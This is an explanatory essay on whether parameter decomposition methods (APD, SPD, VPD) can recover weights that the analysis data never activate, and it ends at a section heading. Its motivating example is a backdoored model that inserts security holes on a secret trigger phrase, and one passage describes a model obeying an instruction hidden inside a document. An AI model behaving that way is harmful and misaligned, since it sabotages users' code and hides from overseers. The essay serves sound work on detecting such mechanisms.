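# Whether parameter decomposition recovers mechanisms that its dataset never activates

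## Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms, and the data this needs

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. These methods split the network's weights (the numbers learned in training) into simpler parts that add up to the original weights, aiming for parts that each carry out one step of the computation. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Several of them later worked at the interpretability company Goodfire and published two successors, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) in June 2025 and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in April 2026.

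All three methods find the parts by running the network on a collection of inputs and checking which parts are necessary for each one. It is less clear what happens to a part that isn't necessary for any of them. Suppose a language model writes sound code for every prompt an analyst has collected, but inserts a security hole whenever the prompt contains a particular phrase. The analyst has the weights but doesn't know the phrase. If the analyst decomposes the weights using the collected prompts, will the circuit that responds to the phrase be among the parts?

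### Weights, activations and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Between layers, the input is represented as a list of numbers, the activation vector, which each layer multiplies by a grid of numbers, its weight matrix. Activations differ from input to input, while the weights stay fixed after training. All the weight matrices can also be written out as one long list, the parameter vector. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which introduced APD, proposes looking for the network's mechanisms by writing the parameter vector as a sum of parameter components, which are vectors with the same number of entries.

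A rank-one matrix is the product of a column vector u and a row vector v. Applied to an activation vector a, it yields u multiplied by the dot product v·a, which measures how far a points along v, so v is called the read direction. Every weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, usually in infinitely many ways, so requiring the parts to add up to the whole does not by itself determine a unique set of parts. SPD and VPD build their decompositions from rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, then group these pieces into larger components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) calls the rank-one pieces subcomponents.

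A matrix can have more meaningful parts than its size suggests, because networks can store more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than an activation vector has dimensions, which is called superposition. The standard illustration is a small network, developed at Anthropic, that compresses five input features into two numbers and then tries to restore all five. After training, the five columns of its weight matrix often point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If the columns have length one and only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, reading the two numbers back out along each column gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours on the pentagon and about −0.81 for each of the other two. Those last four readings should be 0, because their features are absent, and researchers call these errors interference.

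The network removes the false readings with a threshold. It adds a constant, the bias, to each reading and passes the result through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a bias of −0.31 or slightly lower, all four false readings become zero and feature 1 keeps about 0.69 of its strength. The scheme works as long as few features are present at once.

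Braun and colleagues used this network to test APD because its mechanisms are easy to see. When only feature 1 is present, only the first column of the matrix matters. The natural parts are therefore five matrices, each with one column of the original and zeros elsewhere. They add up to the original, each has rank one, and an input with a single feature needs only one of them. A classical factorisation such as the singular value decomposition could find at most two parts, since the original matrix has rank two.

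### Three requirements and a fact about the sky

Braun and colleagues state these properties as general requirements for any decomposition. Parameter-faithfulness means that the components sum to the original weights. This ties the result to the network being studied, since quite different weights could produce the same outputs in another way. Minimality means that the network needs as few components as possible on any one input. Simplicity means that each component involves as few ranks and layers as possible. Lee Sharkey, one of APD's designers, pointed out in a podcast interview (Filan, 2025, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*) that the entire network, taken as one component, would satisfy the first two requirements perfectly, so simplicity is needed to rule it out.

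The APD paper gives the example of a network that stores the fact "The sky is blue" with a single mechanism. That mechanism may involve many neurons across several layers, yet it corresponds to one vector in parameter space. Apollo Research's *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a short announcement of the method, suggests that the weights an attention layer uses to look up the fact could form such a component. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output on a prompt that uses the fact. On a prompt about tax law, one can ablate that part of the weights, or set it to zero, without changing the output. Nearly everything a language model stores is, like this fact, irrelevant to most prompts. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of VPD gives this as the reason to expect that such components exist.

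SPD and VPD express the test's result as a number, the causal importance of a subcomponent on an input. It is 0 if one can remove the subcomponent, wholly or in part, without affecting the output, and 1 if one cannot reduce it at all without doing so. Computing exact values would take far too many trials, so both methods train a function to predict them.

Minimality is defined only relative to a set of inputs. One can check parameter-faithfulness without any inputs, by adding up the components, and can measure a component's rank without them too. Simplicity depends partly on data in practice, since APD penalises complexity only in the components that are active on the current input. Sharkey compares the network to a car. Removing the brakes would change nothing on a stretch of road where the driver does not brake. A log of only such stretches would give no reason to regard the brakes as a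 part of the car with its own job.

### Three datasets

This question involves three sets of data that are easy to confuse. The training data shaped the network's weights. The decomposition dataset supplies the inputs a method uses to check which components the network needs. The deployment data are the inputs the network receives in use.

The APD and SPD papers both define minimality with respect to training data. Their experiments use toy networks with artificially generated inputs, which can be drawn without limit, so the distinction between training data and the data used for decomposition hardly arises. It does arise with language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the paper that introduced VPD, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a model of 67 million parameters that they had trained themselves on part of the Pile, a public text collection. They treat the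 full training distribution as the normal choice for a decomposition, and mention a narrower subset as an option that takes less compute but "would not surface all the model's subcomponents". Developers often keep their training data private, so an analyst studying someone else's model may have to use substitute text.

For a planted trigger, the important gap is between the training data and the decomposition dataset. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, does not update a weight whose incoming activation is always zero, or the weights around a ReLU that always outputs zero. A circuit built to respond to a trigger must therefore have been trained on data containing that trigger, unless someone wrote the weights by hand. An analyst with all the training data would also have the trigger, perhaps without recognising it.

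Deployment differs from both of these datasets in another way, because its new inputs may have had no part in shaping the network. Bushnaq and colleagues cite this gap as one reason to study parameters, arguing that with methods that model only a network's activations, it is hard to predict how the network will perform on a distribution other than the one under study. How much parameter decomposition improves on this depends in part on how it handles mechanisms that its own dataset never activates.

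### How a mechanism can stay unseen

An unseen mechanism is one that no input in the decomposition dataset uses. The VPD paper names two ways that weights can go unused on a single input. The activations may have no component along the direction that the weights read, or a ReLU neuron may not switch on. Either can happen on every input in a dataset, which gives two kinds of unseen mechanism. There is also a third kind of surprise, which involves no unused weights.

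(a) The weights read an empty direction v, meaning that v·a is zero for every activation vector a that the data produce. For example, the trigger phrase might contain a rare symbol that the network represents along a direction no other text activates. On all other text the circuit's weights are multiplied by zero, so removing all or half of them makes no difference. Braun and colleagues note that parameter components will "ignore directions along which there are no activations".

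(b) The data often activate the directions that the weights read, but the result never crosses the threshold of a later nonlinearity. Imagine a neuron with a bias of −1.5 that receives 1 if the text is in French and 1 if the text is about a bank. French text about cooking and English text about banks both give −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. French text about a bank gives +0.5 and activates the neuron. If the dataset has plenty of French text and plenty of text about banks, but no French text about banks, the neuron always outputs zero. Ablating either input weight can only lower the sum, so both weights have a causal importance of zero on this dataset.

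(c) The behaviour comes from a new combination of mechanisms. It has no weights of its own, and arises when mechanisms already in use act together on an input unlike any in the dataset. Suppose a model has one mechanism for carrying out instructions and another for summarising documents, and the dataset has many instructions and many documents, but no document with an instruction hidden inside it. Given such a document, the model may obey the instruction. Unlike in the French bank example, no neuron exists for this purpose, so this is an unseen behaviour rather than an unseen mechanism.

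In a real model, there is no sharp line between (a) and (b). The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 768-entry activation vectors between layers, and with superposition many features must share those dimensions, so a direction that ordinary text leaves empty is probably rare. More often, the activation along the direction will be small, and a later threshold will suppress it. That model's threshold is soft, because it uses GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU. For an input of −0.5, the GELU gives about −0.15, where the ReLU gives zero. A single trigger circuit may also combine both kinds. For example, a detector of kind (b) may recognise the phrase, and the weights that produce the security hole may then read the detector's output, a direction that is empty on ordinary text.

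A separate problem arises when the dataset activates two mechanisms often but always together, like the steering wheel and the speedometer in Filan's version of the car. A decomposition may then report them as one. According to a reply to the forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, VPD should in theory be able to separate two circuits that are both active very often, unless their use is perfectly correlated.

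### What would count as recovery

The components must sum to the parameter vector, so they must include the weights of any mechanism that the dataset never activates. How those weights are distributed among the components determines how much an analyst can learn.

In the best outcome, the decomposition isolates the mechanism in its own component. No input in the dataset would use this component, but an analyst could study its read direction and output to try to work out what would activate it. In the opening example, success would mean finding a candidate for the phrase, or at least a description of the kind of text to try.

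A weaker outcome is that the mechanism is visible only as unexplained weight. In VPD, this weight can be in the Δ-component, which is the difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents and has a causal importance of zero by definition. It can also be in dead subcomponents, whose causal importance is about zero on the whole dataset. A sizeable remainder in these two places would show that the network contains something the dataset does not account for, but not whether that is one mechanism, fifty, or weight left over from the start of training. In the VPD decomposition, only 9,972 of 38,912 subcomponents counted as alive, though this count does not show how much weight the others carried. Subcomponents counted as alive if their mean causal importance was above one in a million, so one that was fully important at one in every two million positions would count as dead. The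 remainder can therefore include very rare mechanisms as well as ones the dataset never activates.

In the worst outcome, the mechanism's weights have merged into subcomponents that the network uses for other purposes. The remainder is small and the list looks complete, so the mechanism is not visible at all. New combinations, kind (c), create a similar problem. Even if every component is correct and listed, the analyst still has to predict what the components will do together. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their own explanations of model behaviour as incomplete on this point, because they have not yet studied in detail how subcomponents interact at the network's nonlinearities.

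### Three positions

One view is that decomposition does not recover unseen mechanisms, because many ways of dividing the unused weights satisfy the objectives equally well and nothing in the data favours the true one. An opposing view is that the weights alone are enough to expose them, because the components must account for the entire parameter vector, including weights that no input uses, and the pressure towards simple components may then separate an unseen mechanism from the rest. A more practical view is that the result does depend on the data, but enough data, ideally everything the network was trained on, will leave few mechanisms unseen. Sharkey leans towards this view in the interview, calling the dependence on the input distribution "in some senses unavoidable" and recommending interpretability work on "as large a distribution as you possibly can".

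## How the three methods use weights and data

The first two positions disagree about whether anything in the training objective favours the true form of a mechanism that no input uses. All three methods find their components by gradient descent on a loss, a sum of terms that each measure one way the current components fall short.

The layer y = 3a₁ + 5a₂, with two inputs and one output, illustrates how each term treats weights that the data never activate. Its weight matrix is the single row (3, 5). In the decomposition dataset, a₁ varies while a₂ is always zero. The weight 5 is an unseen mechanism because it acts on an empty direction, and the correct decomposition is (3, 0) plus (0, 5). None of the papers uses this example, but the formulas in all three apply to it.

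### APD: selecting components by attribution

Let θ_i be the network's i-th weight and P_c,i the i-th entry of component c. APD's faithfulness loss is

L_faithfulness = Σ_i (θ_i − Σ_c P_c,i)²

The faithfulness loss uses no inputs, and it is zero whenever the components add up to the network's weights. For a tiny layer with weights (3, 5), the loss is zero for the components (3, 0) and (0, 5), but also for (3, 5) and (0, 0) and for (3, −2) and (0, 7).

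The other two terms depend on which components the network uses on an input x. Braun and colleagues estimate this from gradients:

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_i (∂f_o/∂θ_i) · P_c,i )² ]

Here f_o is the o-th of the network's d outputs, and ∂f_o/∂θ_i is the rate at which that output changes with weight i. Multiplying each rate by the component's own value for that weight and summing over the weights gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the component were removed. The attribution is the root mean square of these estimates over all outputs. Computing it takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each output. The estimate can be wrong where small weight changes barely affect the output but larger ones do. Braun and colleagues give the example of a saturated softmax, where an attention pattern is almost entirely on one token.

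APD then keeps a fixed number of components per batch of inputs, those with the highest attributions, a rule called batch top-k. For the network that stores five features in two dimensions, a batch held 2,048 inputs and k was 0.211 per input, so APD kept 432 pairs of a component and an input. Let s_c(x) be 1 if APD keeps component c on input x and 0 otherwise. The network runs again with only the kept components, and the minimality loss compares the two outputs:

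L_minimality(x) = D( f(x | θ), f(x | Σ_c s_c(x) P_c) )

D is a measure of difference, such as the mean squared error. For the networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, Braun and colleagues also compared some hidden activations, because the components could otherwise learn to produce the right outputs through different computations.

The simplicity loss approximates rank. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices that are at right angles to each other, and the sizes of these pieces are its singular values λ. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Counting is no use for gradient descent, so APD adds up the singular values raised to a power p of at most 1, a quantity based on what mathematicians call the Schatten norm:

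L_simplicity(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l,m |λ_c,l,m|^p

The indices l and m run over the weight matrices and the singular values of each. Because of the factor s_c(x), a component that APD never keeps contributes nothing, however large or complicated it is. Braun and colleagues also describe a variant without top-k, which they explored less because it did worse in early trials. This variant replaces s_c(x) with a power of the attribution, which is also zero for a component that no input uses.

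On the tiny layer, the gradient of the output with respect to the two weights is (a₁, a₂), which is (a₁, 0) on every input in the dataset. The attribution is 3|a₁| for the component (3, 0) and zero for the component (0, 5), so APD keeps the first and never the second. With p = 1, the value used for the five-feature network, the simplicity cost is 3. If the kept component were (3, 5), the output on every input in the dataset would be the same, but the simplicity cost would be √34, or about 5.8. The simplicity cost therefore favors keeping unused weights out of the components that the network uses. The same holds for larger matrices, because adding weights that read only empty directions to a component that reads nothing along those directions can raise its singular values but never lower them.

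But this pressure ends once the kept components no longer contain the unused weights. If a network had ten unseen mechanisms, APD could put all ten into one component that it never keeps, and its loss would be the same as with ten separate components.

Braun and colleagues found that components often "die" during training, meaning that no training input activates them any more. To allow for this, they used 130 components for a network with 100 functions. A dead component receives no gradient from the minimality or simplicity loss, so the faithfulness loss alone determines its weights from then on.

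### The gradient of a linear layer

The remark that parameter components will "ignore directions along which there are no activations" follows from how gradients reach a weight matrix. Suppose a layer computes y = Wa, and let δ be the gradient of some loss with respect to the layer's output y. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂W = δ aᵀ

which is a column vector times a row vector. Each row of this matrix is a multiple of the activation vector a. Adding up over a dataset gives a matrix whose rows are combinations of the activation vectors that occurred. If no activation vector has any part along some direction, neither does the gradient, and no number of training steps on these inputs will create, remove or reshape a weight along that direction.

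The attribution of a rank-one component uvᵀ has the same structure. For a network with a single output, it is the absolute value of (δ·u)(v·a), where δ is now the gradient of that output with respect to y. The factor v·a is zero when the component reads an empty direction. The factor δ·u is zero when nothing downstream responds to the component's output, for example because that output feeds a ReLU that stays off. Braun and colleagues conclude that components will ignore both empty directions and directions that have no downstream effect. With a smooth nonlinearity such as GELU, δ·u is usually small rather than exactly zero.

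The remark describes the loss terms that use data. For the faithfulness loss, the gradient with respect to entry i of every component is −2(θ_i − Σ_c P_c,i), which is nonzero as long as the sum differs from θ_i. In the tiny layer, this gradient keeps changing the second entry of each component until those entries add up to 5. Because the gradient is the same for every component, it doesn't indicate which of them should hold the 5.

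### SPD: random masks and a price on importance

APD is expensive, since each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and its results depend heavily on choosing the right k. SPD removes both problems. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Bushnaq and colleagues drop the simplicity loss because each subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix. They keep the faithfulness loss but average it over the network's N weights.

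SPD also replaces the attribution with a learned prediction. Each subcomponent has its own small trained neural network, with a hidden layer of 16 neurons in most of the experiments, which converts the subcomponent's inner activation h = v·a into a score. Clipping the score to between 0 and 1 gives the causal importance g.

Bushnaq and colleagues then use g to set the range of allowed ablations. Each subcomponent gets a mask

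m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so m is uniform between g and 1. At g = 0.95, for example, a subcomponent can lose up to five per cent of its weight. Multiplying every subcomponent by its mask gives new weight matrices W′, and the stochastic reconstruction loss compares the resulting output with the original:

L_stochastic(x) = D( f(x | W′), f(x | W) )

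One random draw per input at each step was enough. A layerwise version masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others unchanged, which makes the training signal less noisy.

These losses alone would allow a useless solution in which g = 1 for every subcomponent and nothing is ever ablated. SPD therefore adds the importance minimality loss, the sum of g^p over all subcomponents. This loss pushes every g down, while the reconstruction losses push g up wherever an ablation would change the output. These two pressures balance only for subcomponents that some input uses.

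A subcomponent with an empty read direction has h = 0 on every input, so its small network always receives the same number and returns the same g. Ablating the subcomponent never changes the output, so the penalty drives g to zero. For the tiny layer, the decomposition (3, 0) + (0, 5) ends with g = 1 for the first subcomponent whenever a₁ is not negligible and g = 0 for the second. The single subcomponent (3, 5) also has g = 1 on those inputs and reproduces the output equally well, so the two decompositions have the same loss.

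This difference from APD comes from a deliberate improvement. APD's simplicity loss penalised the size of the weights, which made components come out too small, a fault called shrinkage. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that SPD avoids shrinkage because it penalises the importance values, not the size of the weights directly. Without a penalty on size, though, the objective no longer discourages including unused weights in a subcomponent that the network uses.

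According to Bushnaq and colleagues, another advantage is that gradients flow through every subcomponent on every input, whereas in APD they flowed only through the kept ones. This lets a subcomponent recover if training switches it off by mistake. Giving the cut-off function a slope of 0.01 below zero also allows recovery, because a negative score can then rise again. Neither feature helps unless the subcomponent matters on some training input. For a subcomponent uvᵀ with mask m, input activation a and output gradient δ, the gradient with respect to u is m(v·a)δ, which is zero if the activations have no component along v. The gradient with respect to v is m(u·δ)a, so it can change v only along directions in which activations occur.

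When SPD decomposed the five-feature network with 20 subcomponents, the 15 superfluous ones ended up with negligible weights. The data can explain this without a penalty on weight size. Every input feature of that network occurs in the dataset, so a leftover subcomponent with sizable weights would respond to at least one of them, and randomly masking it would change the output. Masking would not have this effect on a subcomponent that reads only a direction the data never activates.

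### VPD: the Δ-component

In SPD the subcomponents add up to the original weights only approximately. VPD makes the sum exact by counting the Δ-component as one more part of each matrix:

Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Braun and colleagues had pointed out that a leftover part of this kind can hide a bad decomposition. For example, the components could be networks that are each expert at one task and unrelated to the network under study, plus a last component equal to whatever is missing from the sum. The components then sum exactly to the original network, and any input needs only one of them, yet the decomposition gives no information about the original network. To rule this out, they required that the output stay the same when any combination of the inactive components is partly removed. The experts would fail this requirement because they would no longer produce the right output with the leftover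 component half present.

VPD applies this remedy to the Δ-component. The component's importance is fixed at zero, so its mask can take any value between 0 and 1 at any position in a text. Bushnaq and colleagues include Δ in both the random and the adversarial ablations. If Δ contains weight that the network needs on the dataset, ablating that weight will raise the reconstruction losses, and training will move it into a subcomponent.

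The Δ-L2 loss also pushes Δ towards zero, and it depends only on the weights. It penalises the mean squared difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Its coefficient was 10 million, against 0.5 for each reconstruction loss. By the end of the run on the 67-million-parameter model, the mean squared difference was 0.0000024, so a typical entry of Δ was about 0.0015. Multiplied by the coefficient, this contributed about 24.0 of the total loss of 24.62. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the exact coefficient matters little. They advise raising it by factors of ten until the subcomponents, without Δ and without masks, reproduce the network's behaviour almost perfectly.

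The Δ-L2 loss penalizes leaving an unseen mechanism's weight in Δ. In the tiny layer, leaving the 5 in Δ gives a mean squared difference of 12.5, before the coefficient. Putting it in a dead subcomponent or adding it to the subcomponent that reads a₁ adds nothing to the loss. The penalty forces the weight into the subcomponents but is the same whichever one receives it.

The order of training also matters. The first 400 steps used no inputs and adjusted the vectors u and v to make Δ small. After these steps, the subcomponents already hold much of the network, including any unseen mechanisms, in an arrangement that depends partly on their random starting values. The data terms can then rearrange the parts that the activations use. They can also alter unused weights indirectly, because each subcomponent has only one column vector u, and changing it affects everything the subcomponent holds.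 Bushnaq and colleagues set weight decay to zero, so training does not gradually shrink the unused weights.

VPD decomposes the 24 matrices in the model's attention and MLP layers, but not the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector. If a trigger were a single rare token, VPD would decompose the weights that respond to it but not the token's own embedding.

### VPD: ablations chosen to do damage

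Random masks test typical combinations of ablations, but the definition of causal importance covers all of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained on a language model with random masks only, they could find particular ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the output worse than random. VPD therefore adds a loss for which a second optimiser, the adversary, chooses the masks:

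L_adversarial = max_r (1/B) Σ_b D( f(x_b | W), f(x_b | W′(r)) )

B is the number of texts x_b in the batch, and D is now the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The masks are again m = g + (1 − g) r, but each r now comes from gradient ascent, which changes it in the direction that increases D while keeping it between 0 and 1. Each training step takes three of these adversarial steps, then adjusts the subcomponents and importance values to reduce D.

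An adversary that could choose its masks freely would be too strong. In a network with superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise to the result, and the noise mostly cancels. The adversary could change the output of even a correctly decomposed network by removing only the circuits whose noise is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to find systematic faults, so they keep it from tuning its masks to individual texts. During training, one set of values r carries over from batch to batch while the texts change. During evaluation, the adversary starts afresh on each batch and must use the same values for every text in it.

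VPD's adversary searches only over r. The texts x_b come from the decomposition dataset, and nothing in the formula changes them. The word "adversary" could suggest otherwise, because in much of machine learning an adversarial attack is a search for an input that makes a model misbehave. Searching over texts as well would be a different and harder optimisation. It would look for text on which the supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter, which comes close to looking for a trigger.

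When a subcomponent has an empty read direction, the gradient of the loss with respect to its mask, (δ·u)(v·a), is zero on every text in the dataset. The adversary's search therefore leaves the subcomponent's r at its starting value, however many steps it takes.

VPD also keeps the random masks, and at each step it applies both types of mask to a random subset of the weight matrices. It replaces SPD's small separate networks with a single eight-layer transformer, which reads the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text and predicts all the importance values at once. So, unlike in SPD, the predicted importance of a subcomponent with an empty read direction could in principle vary from text to text. However, raising it above zero would not lower the reconstruction losses and would increase the minimality losses.

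### VPD: the price of frequent use

A rank-one subcomponent can serve two unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when the activations pointed along its read direction and another when they pointed the opposite way. The importance minimality loss does not discourage this, because splitting the subcomponent in two would leave the total number of uses the same or increase it.

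The frequency minimality loss is meant to encourage such splits. For each subcomponent, let s be the sum of g^p over all positions in the batch, which is roughly the number of positions where the subcomponent matters. A batch of 64 texts with 512 tokens each has 32,768 positions. With the two minimality losses combined, the cost of each subcomponent is proportional to

s + ½ s log₂(1 + s)

The logarithm makes the penalty per use grow with the number of uses. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this form partly by counting the bits needed to describe the network. Suppose two mechanisms are each used at 500 positions and never together. If one subcomponent handles both, s is 1,000 and the penalty, s log₂(1 + s), is about 9,970. With a separate subcomponent for each, the penalties total about 8,970, which is about 1,000 less.

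By the same formula, separating a mechanism used at one position in the batch from one used at 1,000 others still saves about 10. If the rare mechanism is not used at all, s is 1,000 before the split, and the two subcomponents have values of 1,000 and 0 after it, so the split saves nothing. The frequency loss can therefore reward a decomposition for isolating a very rare mechanism, but only in batches where the mechanism appears.

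The power p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. With p = 2, an importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty, which makes early training easier. With p = 0.4, it adds about 0.16, so by the end the importance of subcomponents that no input needs is pushed strongly toward zero. Bushnaq and colleagues advise starting with more subcomponents than necessary, up to about twice as many, and using the sharp gap between live and dead ones to find how many are in use. A subcomponent that held an unseen mechanism would fall on the dead side of the gap, together with the spare ones.

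### Which terms affect a component that no input uses

The table lists every loss term of the three methods. The last column shows how much each term adds to the loss for a component whose ablation changes nothing on any input in the dataset.

| Method | Loss term | Measures weights directly? | Depends on data? | Cost of a component that no input uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APD | Faithfulness | Yes | No | None, but the sum is wrong without its weights |
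| APD | Minimality (top-k reconstruction) | No | Yes | None |
| APD | Simplicity (Schatten norm) | Yes, for kept components | Yes, to decide which to keep | None |
| SPD | Faithfulness | Yes | No | None, but the sum is wrong without its weights |
| SPD | Stochastic reconstruction | No | Yes | None |
| SPD | Layerwise stochastic reconstruction | No | Yes | None |
| SPD | Importance minimality | No | Yes | None once its importance is zero |
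| VPD | Δ-L2 | Yes | No | None in a subcomponent, its mean squared weight in Δ |
| VPD | Stochastic reconstruction | No | Yes | None |
| VPD | Adversarial reconstruction | No | Yes | None |
| VPD | Importance minimality | No | Yes | None once its importance is zero |
| VPD | Frequency minimality | No | Yes | None once its importance is zero |

Only the faithfulness terms, including Δ-L2, constrain a component that the dataset never activates. They require its weights to be included in the sum of the components, but they depend only on that sum, so they are the same however those weights are divided. APD's simplicity loss has an indirect effect because it favours moving unused weights out of the components that the network uses, though not into separate components of their own. SPD and VPD have no equivalent. For the tiny layer, their losses are the same for (3, 0) + (0, 5), for (3, 5) alone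 and for (3, −2) + (0, 7).

Ablation creates an exception, because removing some of the weights can put a network into a state that no input in the dataset produces. The reconstruction losses therefore sometimes depend on a neuron that is inactive on all the data. For example, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.5 might receive 1 if a text is in French and −1 if it is formal. The dataset's French text is all formal, which gives −0.5, so the neuron stays off. It also stays off on all the English text, and its response to informal French is never observed.

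Suppose a decomposition puts the French weight and the formality weight in separate subcomponents. Ablating the formality weight on a formal French text gives +0.5, which turns the neuron on and changes the output. The formality subcomponent then needs a causal importance of at least 0.5 on such texts, which the minimality losses penalise. If one subcomponent holds both weights, its inner activation on formal French is zero, so no ablation of it turns the neuron on, and its importance can be zero everywhere. The objective therefore favours keeping the two weights together, which is the more accurate description of the neuron.

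How often this happens in a real network is unknown. It depends on whether something that ablation can remove is suppressing a mechanism, or whether an ablation in an earlier layer pushes activations into a direction that is normally empty. Ablation provides no such clue about a neuron that has only positive weights and fires only when two signals arrive together, because ablating either weight only makes the neuron less likely to fire.

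## The case that unseen mechanisms are not recovered

The faithfulness loss fixes only the sum of the components, and every other loss term depends on what the network does on the decomposition dataset. If two decompositions have exactly the same loss and only one lists the unseen mechanism, the objective does not favour that one, so even a perfect optimiser might not find it. A sceptic who argues this way does not have to assume weak optimisers or small models, but does need an example of such a pair and some reason to think that such pairs are common.

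### A column that the data never use

Take a layer y = Wx with three inputs and two outputs. The columns of W are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, 1), and input 3 is zero throughout the decomposition dataset. Let eᵢᵀ be the row vector that reads input i alone. The natural decomposition has one subcomponent per column:

W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + w₃e₃ᵀ

Because w₃ equals w₁ + w₂, two subcomponents are also enough:

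W = w₁(e₁ + e₃)ᵀ + w₂(e₂ + e₃)ᵀ

This two-part split leaves nothing over, and the third mechanism is not on the list. None of the papers works through this case, but SPD's four losses are simple enough to check one at a time.

The faithfulness loss is zero for both splits because both add up to W exactly. The importance values are also the same. SPD predicts a subcomponent's importance from its inner activation, which for w₁(e₁ + e₃)ᵀ is x₁ + x₃. When x₃ is zero, this equals x₁, the inner activation of w₁e₁ᵀ. The masked layer then outputs m₁x₁w₁ + m₂x₂w₂ under either split, for any random masks, because the extra term in the three-part split, m₃x₃w₃, is zero. The stochastic reconstruction loss and its layerwise version are therefore the same for both splits, as is the importance minimality loss once the importance of w₃e₃ᵀ has fallen to zero.

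VPD's loss terms are also equal for the two splits, for the same reasons. Its adversary can change only the masks, and the number of uses is the same in both. APD does distinguish the two splits. With p = 1, its simplicity loss is √2 for each component of the two-part split and 1 for each used component of the three-part split. As in the two-input layer, this pressure only moves the unseen column out of the used components.

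An analyst given the two-part split would look at the inputs on which w₁(e₁ + e₃)ᵀ matters and label it "input 1". The label would be correct for the whole dataset. But if the analyst deleted the subcomponent to remove the network's response to input 1, the response to input 3 would also change, from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and no test on the dataset would detect this change.

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe an idealised setting with no batch noise and no rounding error, in which inactive mechanisms have no influence at all on the output. There, they argue, any importance penalty above zero should suffice to make the desired decomposition the global optimum. The three-column layer meets all these conditions. If inputs 1 and 2 often occur alone, the three-part split is indeed a global optimum, but so is the two-part split, and so are infinitely many others. For any numbers α and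 β,

W = w₁(e₁ + αe₃)ᵀ + w₂(e₂ + βe₃)ᵀ + (w₃ − αw₁ − βw₂)e₃ᵀ

Setting α and β to 0 gives the three-part split, and setting both to 1 gives the two-part split. With α = 3 and β = −1, the last piece becomes (−2, 2)e₃ᵀ. The decomposition then contains a dead subcomponent that reads input 3 and writes (−2, 2), although the network's actual response to that input is (1, 1). A decomposition can therefore contain a subcomponent that reads an empty direction without having recovered the mechanism.

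A smaller dataset leaves the decomposition more freedom. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, using just two sentences about athletes. The sentences contain fewer than twenty tokens, so the activations entering any one matrix span fewer than twenty directions, and the data never activates the rest. Christensen and Smith observe that the share of a model one can explain depends on how much data the decomposition uses. They also warn that when the share is small, unused components can become "targets for the decomposed model to write new computation into". To address this, they added losses that mask only a random subset of the layers at a time, so that the decomposition cannot rely on any subcomponent being consistently important. These losses use the same two sentences, so they restrict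 what the decomposition does on those sentences and leave the unactivated directions as free as before.

An unseen mechanism can disappear completely only if the column it writes is a combination of columns that used subcomponents of the same matrix already write. If w₃ had a nonzero third entry and w₁ and w₂ had zeros there, no choice of α and β would absorb it. In VPD's decomposition of a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues count 848 live subcomponents in the second of the four layers, spread over six matrices. One of these matrices writes to 3,072 neurons, and even if all 848 subcomponents belonged to it, their columns would span at most 848 of the 3,072 dimensions. An unseen mechanism writing in a random direction would leave at least 72 per cent of its squared weight outside that span on average, so most of it would have to show up as a remainder. A trigger circuit's direction would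 not be random, though, if it reused neurons that ordinary text also uses. The first layer has 3,709 live subcomponents, and most of its matrices write vectors of only 768 entries, so unseen mechanisms could disappear more easily there.

### Inputs that break the tie

The tie depends on input 3 being absent. The table shows how many subcomponents must have an importance of 1 under each split, for inputs with and without input 3.

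| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Output | Three-part split | Two-part split |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (2, 2) | 3 | 2 |

When input 3 occurs alone, the two-part split needs both of its subcomponents to produce (1, 1), while the three-part split needs one, so the importance minimality loss is lower for the three-part split. In the toy networks that store features in superposition, Bushnaq and colleagues made each feature present with probability 0.05. If the three inputs here were independent and equally rare, input 3 would be alone in about 90 per cent of its appearances, and the three-part split would use 0.9 fewer subcomponents per appearance on average.

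The last two rows limit the result. If input 3 only appeared with input 1, the two splits would still tie, and if all three inputs always appeared together, the loss would favour the two-part split. A trigger phrase never appears alone, since the surrounding text uses many other mechanisms, but most of these don't affect the comparison. Only mechanisms whose columns help make up w₃ can preserve the tie.

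### A neuron that never switches on

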